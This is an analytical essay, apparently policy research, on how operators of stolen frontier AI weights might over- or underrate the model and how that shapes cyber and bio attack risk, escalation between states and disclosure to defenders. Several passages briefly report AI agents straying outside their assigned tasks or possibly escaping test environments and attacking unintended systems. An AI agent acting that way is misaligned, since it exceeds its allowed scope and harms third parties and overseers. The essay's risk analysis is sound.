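A simple example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose an operator attacks whenever their estimated chance of success, multiplied by the value of success, exceeds the cost of trying. If success is worth 100 and an attempt costs 20, they attack when they think the chance is above 20%. Now suppose 100 operators each hold a copy of the same stolen model and can attack at most once.

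| True chance of success | What the operators believe | Attacks | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | All believe 30% | 100 | 30 |
| 30% | 80 believe 10%, 20 believe 30% | 20 | 6 |
| 5% | All believe 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 believe 40%, 50 believe 5% | 50 | 2.5 |

When the true chance of success is 30%, underestimation prevents 24 of the 30 attacks that would have succeeded. When it is 5%, overestimation leads to 50 attacks that well-informed operators would not have tried, and two or three of them succeed. Error can therefore lower or raise the total harm. It can also leave the number of attacks unchanged. An operator who believes the chance is 90% when it is 30% would have attacked even with an accurate estimate, but overconfidence may still lead them to choose a harder target or prepare less.

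Real attackers also seem to weigh risks against rewards. *php2shell*, a post by the security firm Hacktron, discusses a serious flaw in PHP, the software behind most websites. Days after researchers disclosed it, attackers were scanning for vulnerable sites and trying to break in, but by 26 October 2026 there was no convincing public evidence of mass exploitation. The post suggests that the risk of prison and the difficulty of turning stolen data into money may deter attackers, who may also lack a model good enough to adapt the exploit to each target. In Hacktron's test, Claude Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol each adapted a working exploit to a new target in under seven hours, while three open-weight models failed.

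A stolen frontier model would give an attacker the skill they lack. It would also make an attempt less risky, because the developer could no longer trace the misuse to an account. It would not make stolen data easier to sell.

### Repeated attempts, failures and spread

The table treats the choice to attack as a single decision, so it leaves out learning. Suppose that each month one in ten of the remaining sceptics finds a better set-up, or hears of someone else's success, and corrects their belief to 30%. After six months, about 37 of the 80 would have attacked, adding about 11 successes to the original six. After a year, the total would be about 23. Underestimation would therefore have delayed most of the harm it seemed to prevent, though the delay would have given defenders more time to prepare.

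Overconfident operators also learn, but they do so by attempting attacks. Suppose each of the 50 holds the 40% belief as if it came from two successes in five trials, and gives each new failure the same weight as one of those trials. They would stop after five failures, when their estimate had fallen to two in ten. Five independent attempts with a true chance of 5% give about a 23% chance of at least one success. About 11 of the 50 would succeed before giving up, compared with two or three if each made only one attempt. An arrest, or a target that notices the first attempt, would lower that number.

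Failed attacks can do damage too. A botched intrusion can take a hospital's computers offline, and a failed attempt to grow a pathogen can infect the people growing it. If a failure does a tenth as much harm as a success, the 47 or 48 failures in the table's last row together do nearly twice as much harm as the successes. But failures can also give defenders a warning and a sample of the attacker's tools.

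The operator also decides based on their own gain, which may have little to do with the harm to others. Suppose one successful attack in 20 spreads out of control, as NotPetya did, and does 100 times the intended damage. The average successful attack then does nearly six times the damage the operator intended.

AI agents add a way for attacks to spread, because they can stray from their task. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes an experiment by the firm A Security in which each model investigated 100 leads about possible flaws in specially built web applications. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reported findings outside its assigned lead on at least 4.5% of leads, compared with under 2.5% for the other models. This happened only in a test, but at that rate an operator working through 1,000 leads would have at least 45 chances to affect something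 they hadn't meant to.

### Cheap attacks and expensive ones

Underestimation may give little protection in cybersecurity, where an attempt may cost so little that an operator would skip it only if almost certain of failure. If an attempt costs 2 instead of 20, an operator attacks whenever it believes its chance of success is above 2%. The 80 sceptics who put their chance at 10% would then attack as well, and the average number of successes would return to 30.

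Recent tests suggest that the computing, at least, is cheap. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI built without planting a route for attackers. The models received only an objective. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. A thief who judged GPT-6.2 Astra by GPT-5.6 Sol's record would have put its chance of success near zero, but could have discovered the mistake with a single run.

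Attacks on real companies wouldn't necessarily succeed as often as those in AISI's test. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection on its machines but no security staff, one important Windows defence was off, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. The $168 figure also excludes the operator's risk of being discovered and punished. However, AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could improve the results.

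In biology, attempts are so slow and dangerous that an operator's belief about the model can decide whether they try at all. A small extremist group that underrates a stolen model may abandon the idea, while one that overrates it may spend a year on work that fails. The overconfident group will probably fail, but if 50 such groups each had a true chance of one in 1,000, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 5%. With a contagious agent, the expected harm from that 5% chance could exceed all the harm from the failures.

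Underestimating an agent that works unsupervised can cause harm directly. An operator who thinks the agent can't leave its test environment has little reason to build strong barriers, and the agent may then attack strangers even though no one decided to attack. The table omits this harm because it covers only deliberate attacks. Overestimation is also dangerous, since an operator who trusts the agent's judgement may let it run for days without checking which systems it has entered.

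These dangers differ among the three kinds of operator. A state programme can fund enough testing to correct many errors before it acts, but the errors that remain could do the most damage. A rival AI company probably wants the model for its own products and research, so overrating it mostly wastes money. If the company underrates the model, it may guard the copy carelessly or sell it cheaply, which could spread the model to others even if the company never attacks anyone. A small group that buys the copy could be less able to use it than the company but more willing to do harm.

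### How long a stolen lead lasts

An error in judging a stolen model's capabilities matters most while the model can do things that freely available models can't. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on its capabilities index. The average gap was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (1 June 2026) reports that the lag had widened slightly since October 2025.

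The lag in cybersecurity may be longer. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July, tested two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched one released five months before. On The Last Ones, the 32-step practice attack, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model almost seven months older, while DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as even a weaker model released seven months before it. AISI puts the overall lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. AISI made no special effort at elicitation, so it probably underestimated the open models slightly. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates the lag for the later GLM-5.3, using Epoch AI's cyber index.

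The lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows every day until someone publishes a better open model. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November and 93 days behind on 3 December. The newsletter Interconnects warns that comparisons like Epoch AI's use simple, standardised set-ups instead of the scaffolds in which developers train their models. The measured lag could therefore differ from what a skilled attacker would see.

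If the stolen model's lead over open models lasts about four months, slow testing can use up much of it. An operator who needs three months to find a good scaffold has one month left in which the stolen model can do more than a free download. A laboratory trial as long as Hong and colleagues' would take eight weeks, about half the lead. An operator who underrates the model for all four months gets little from the theft beyond what a later open model would have provided. The danger continues after the lead ends, because a similar capability is then available to everyone, usually with instructions.

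The arrival of a comparable open model could also correct the operator's mistake. People would experiment with it and publish what worked, and the operator could try the same methods on the stolen weights. An operator who overrates the model, knowing that the lead will soon disappear, may instead attack early and skip the tests that would have shown the error.

All these lags are measured from the day a developer releases a closed model, but Raschka points out that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a thief took a model six months before its release and open models caught up four months after release, the thief's lead would last ten months. Delays before release may be growing. Portfolio.hu's *Saját fejlesztőik is aggódnak az új AI-modellek miatt* (2026) summarises an Axios report that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic disagree about whether to release their next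 models. Much of that report relies on anonymous sources, but OpenAI told Axios that new safety requirements may slow its releases. A thief who took a model that its developer was holding back would have the longest lead and the fewest published results to judge it by.

### What a thief still has to pay for

A thief who steals the weights avoids the cost of training the model but still has to pay to run it. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, considers what would happen if developers stopped enlarging their training runs and improved models mainly by using more computing power on each task. The stolen weights would then be worth no more than the cost of the training they saved, which was falling about fourfold a year. A thief who used the model on the scale of a leading company would pay far more to run it than its developer had paid to train it.

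Ord's rule of thumb is that a tenfold increase in computing per task has about the same effect as a fivefold increase in training, so a hundredfold increase per task matches about a 25-fold increase in training. A poor operator could therefore have, in effect, a much weaker model than a rich one with the same weights. Ord also observes that many methods of using extra computing stop helping at some point, and that getting further takes substantial research. A thief with plenty of chips but without the developer's methods might be unable to use most of the chips well.

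Ord's argument depends on where the extra computing goes and how heavily the thief uses the model. If developers use the extra computing during training, much of the benefit ends up in the weights, and the thief gets that part without paying for it. A rival company serving millions of customers would face the full running costs, but a state programme trying to break into ten networks might need only a few thousand dollars' worth of computing at AISI's prices. Running costs therefore reduce the value of stolen weights mostly for the rival company, which is the less likely of the two to attack anyone.

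A small group may underrate a stolen model because it lacks the time and chips to test it, even if it could afford the electricity. Suppose an operator wants to try 20 scaffolds ten times each on a target like Zero Energy. At $168 a run, the 200 runs would add $33,600 to its costs, which is little compared with the value of a frontier model. But at 15.4 hours each, they would take 128 days if run one after another, longer than the average four-month lead. With enough hardware to run 20 copies at once, they would take less than a week.

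Help Net Security reports that the attackers in Symantec's study made their victims pay the running costs, which also kept the attackers anonymous. This would be harder with a stolen frontier model, because the operator would have to find hardware powerful enough to run it, copy the model there and risk losing control of it.

### Who would want a stolen model

Beliefs about a model also affect who tries to acquire it. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), describes people and organisations as comparing the value of an AI capability with the cost of acquiring it. That cost tends to fall as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads, so more of them find the capability worth acquiring. Export controls and similar measures raise the cost again and delay acquisition. They have most effect on those near the *adoption margin*, for whom value and cost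 are almost equal.

A would-be thief can act only on what they believe a model is worth, so more people would try to steal an overrated model and fewer would try to steal an underrated one. The effect is probably small on a state programme, which would want frontier weights anyway, and on a small group that couldn't steal them. It could change the decision of a rival company that has the skill but fears prosecution. Overestimation also makes enforcement harder, because the authorities have to watch everyone who wants the model, including those who couldn't use it.

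Once a copy is circulating, getting it may take almost no money or effort. Even people who doubt that the model is useful may then take it, so an error about its value affects what they do with it more than who has it.

A well-informed thief would also discount a stolen model's value by what freely available models can already do. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* reports a test by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models, on two simulated corporate networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved users, completed about 81% of the objectives, and an open-weight DeepSeek model completed 73%. DeepSeek cost $2 to $3 an attempt, compared with $17 to $46 for OpenAI's model. The gap was wider in the harder scenario, where the attacker had to move from one company's network into another's. OpenAI's model completed 27 of the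 31 objectives there, and DeepSeek completed 21.

In A Security's test, the two open-weight models matched or beat every closed model, including GPT-5.6 Sol. In Hacktron's test, only the closed models succeeded. One possible explanation is that the best closed models are better mainly at the hardest work. If so, an operator who tried a stolen model on ordinary tasks would see little improvement over a free one and might conclude that the theft had been pointless, underrating the abilities that made the model worth stealing.

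Sytsma expects that controls on models will eventually weaken, and recommends using the time until then to protect the other things an attacker needs. These might include materials and laboratory equipment in biology, and unpatched flaws in cybersecurity. Such measures would help against both errors, because an operator who lacks something the attack requires fails whether or not they have judged the model correctly.

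### Escalation between states

A state that misjudges a stolen model could start or worsen a conflict, which is a separate danger from the spread of weapons to new groups. Nobody has publicly documented a case, so this argument rests on reasoning. A government might believe that the model could disable a rival's power grid or see through its defences, and then make threats it couldn't carry out. If the rival refused to give in, the government might have to back down or use conventional force.

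A state that places a high value on a lead in AI could act on thin evidence. RAND's *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) examines when an early lead in artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human-level abilities, would turn into lasting economic dominance and when rivals would erode it. A state that expected a lasting advantage might accept an operation with a very small chance of success. If success is worth 10,000 and an attempt costs 20, any believed chance above 0.2% is enough. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI adviser, as saying that with a lead of six to nine months over China, "every month counts". Someone who thinks this way may not want to spend three months on testing.

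A state could also know exactly how well its model breaks into computers and still misjudge the consequences. Suppose it plans ten operations and believes each has a 1% chance of provoking retaliation. It would then put the chance that at least one does at about 10%. If the true chance is 5% each, because agents stray into hospital or foreign company networks, the overall chance is about 40%. A victim whose hospitals fail may be unable to tell an accident from a deliberate attack.

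The victim can also misjudge the model. A government that knew a rival had stolen frontier weights might assume the rival could use them as well as the developer, and strike first or retaliate for something the rival hadn't done. This could happen even if the rival underestimated the model. Accurate judgment doesn't guarantee peace either, since a state that correctly judges itself stronger may attack for that reason. Late discovery could be especially dangerous, because a state that underrated a model for three months before learning what it could do would have a reason to hurry in the one month it had left to use it.

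### Publishing the developer's results

A developer that publishes detailed test results informs both defenders and thieves. *The Singapore Consensus* is a set of research priorities that grew out of a conference of more than 100 participants from 11 countries. In it, Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) argue that companies and countries may share an interest in warning one another when a new system poses a global risk of criminal misuse. But they say that methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities "could be sensitive to share".

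In the simple model, a published score changes what operators believe, while a published method can also raise their true chance of success. Both could be harmful when operators underrate a strong model. If a published score led the 80 sceptics to believe the chance was 30%, the average number of successes would rise from 6 to 30. A method that also raised the true chance to 60% would bring the average to 60.

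Whether publication does more good than harm then depends on how much defenders improve. Suppose they strengthen their systems but attackers don't notice. All 100 still attack, and defenders have to cut the chance of success from 30% to 6% to get back to six successes. If attackers do notice, defenders only need to cut the chance below 20%, because then nobody finds an attack worthwhile. Real attackers have different costs and aims, so a cut of a third wouldn't stop them all. But the comparison is a reason to publicise improvements in defence along with the capabilities that prompted them.

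When operators overrate a weak model, publishing honest test results reduces harm. If the 50 overconfident operators believed a report that the chance was only 5%, none would attack. They might not believe it, since the developer of a stolen model has an interest in playing down its danger. Results from an independent body such as AISI would probably be more convincing. However, a detailed list of failures could help a competent operator avoid repeating them.

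Withholding everything would leave defenders guessing too. AISI calls the months before open models catch up a "preparation time" for defenders, who can use it well only if they know what is coming. In early December 2026 the US government and eight companies urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. The blogger Zvi, in *AI #197*, links the appeal to an official statement on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity. Organisations can act on such a warning and start replacing vulnerable encryption without knowing how to break it.

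A reasonable compromise before any theft is for the developer to publish scores, comparisons with human experts and the kinds of system at risk, but share prompts, scaffolds and training methods only with trusted evaluators. OpenAI's treatment of Astra comes fairly close to this. The compromise is imperfect because an operator can still learn from the published facts. For example, if they know how many hours a successful attack took, they can tell that their own runs were too short.

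### Telling defenders after a theft

A theft makes it more important to brief defenders, who need to know what the stolen model can attack. It also makes the developer's methods more sensitive, because a leaked copy of the scaffold could be very useful to the thief.

The developer could give different recipients different parts of its record. Software makers would need the flaws the model found in their products. Operators of power grids and hospitals could receive a description of the attacks that worked and the traces they left, while health agencies could learn which steps in biology the model helped with most. A few government teams with strong security could have the full methods, so they could repeat the tests and look for abilities the developer missed. The developer should also share what its logs show about the model's behaviour, since a tendency to break out of test environments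 would endanger people the thief never meant to attack.

Some evidence suggests that early access helps defenders. Mediafax cites a paper on 13 large American firms that received Claude Mythos Preview through Anthropic's Project Glasswing in April. They disclosed about 120% more flaws, or roughly 36 extra per firm each month, compared with 267 Chinese technology firms that had no access. The gain was only about 40% compared with 26 large firms outside China. Even the smaller figure is uncertain, because Anthropic chose the participants and the paper counts only disclosed flaws. The firms also had the model itself, and a written briefing might achieve much less.

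Defenders may also need a version of the model with fewer refusals. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that when Hugging Face investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents, safeguards on leading closed models misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack, so the company turned to open-weight models. In a letter that July, more than 70 companies argued that defenders need models comparable to their attackers'. Anthropic's Dario Amodei disputed a related claim, that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. After a theft, the developer could give vetted defenders the same model with fewer refusals, without publishing the weights.

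The developer should brief defenders quickly because the thief is learning to use the model in the meantime. If the developer took three months to agree on what to share with whom, most of a four-month lead would be gone, and the thief might already have found a working set-up. A defender who reads in the briefing that the model couldn't break a certain system should keep strengthening that system, because the thief may find a better set-up than the one tested.
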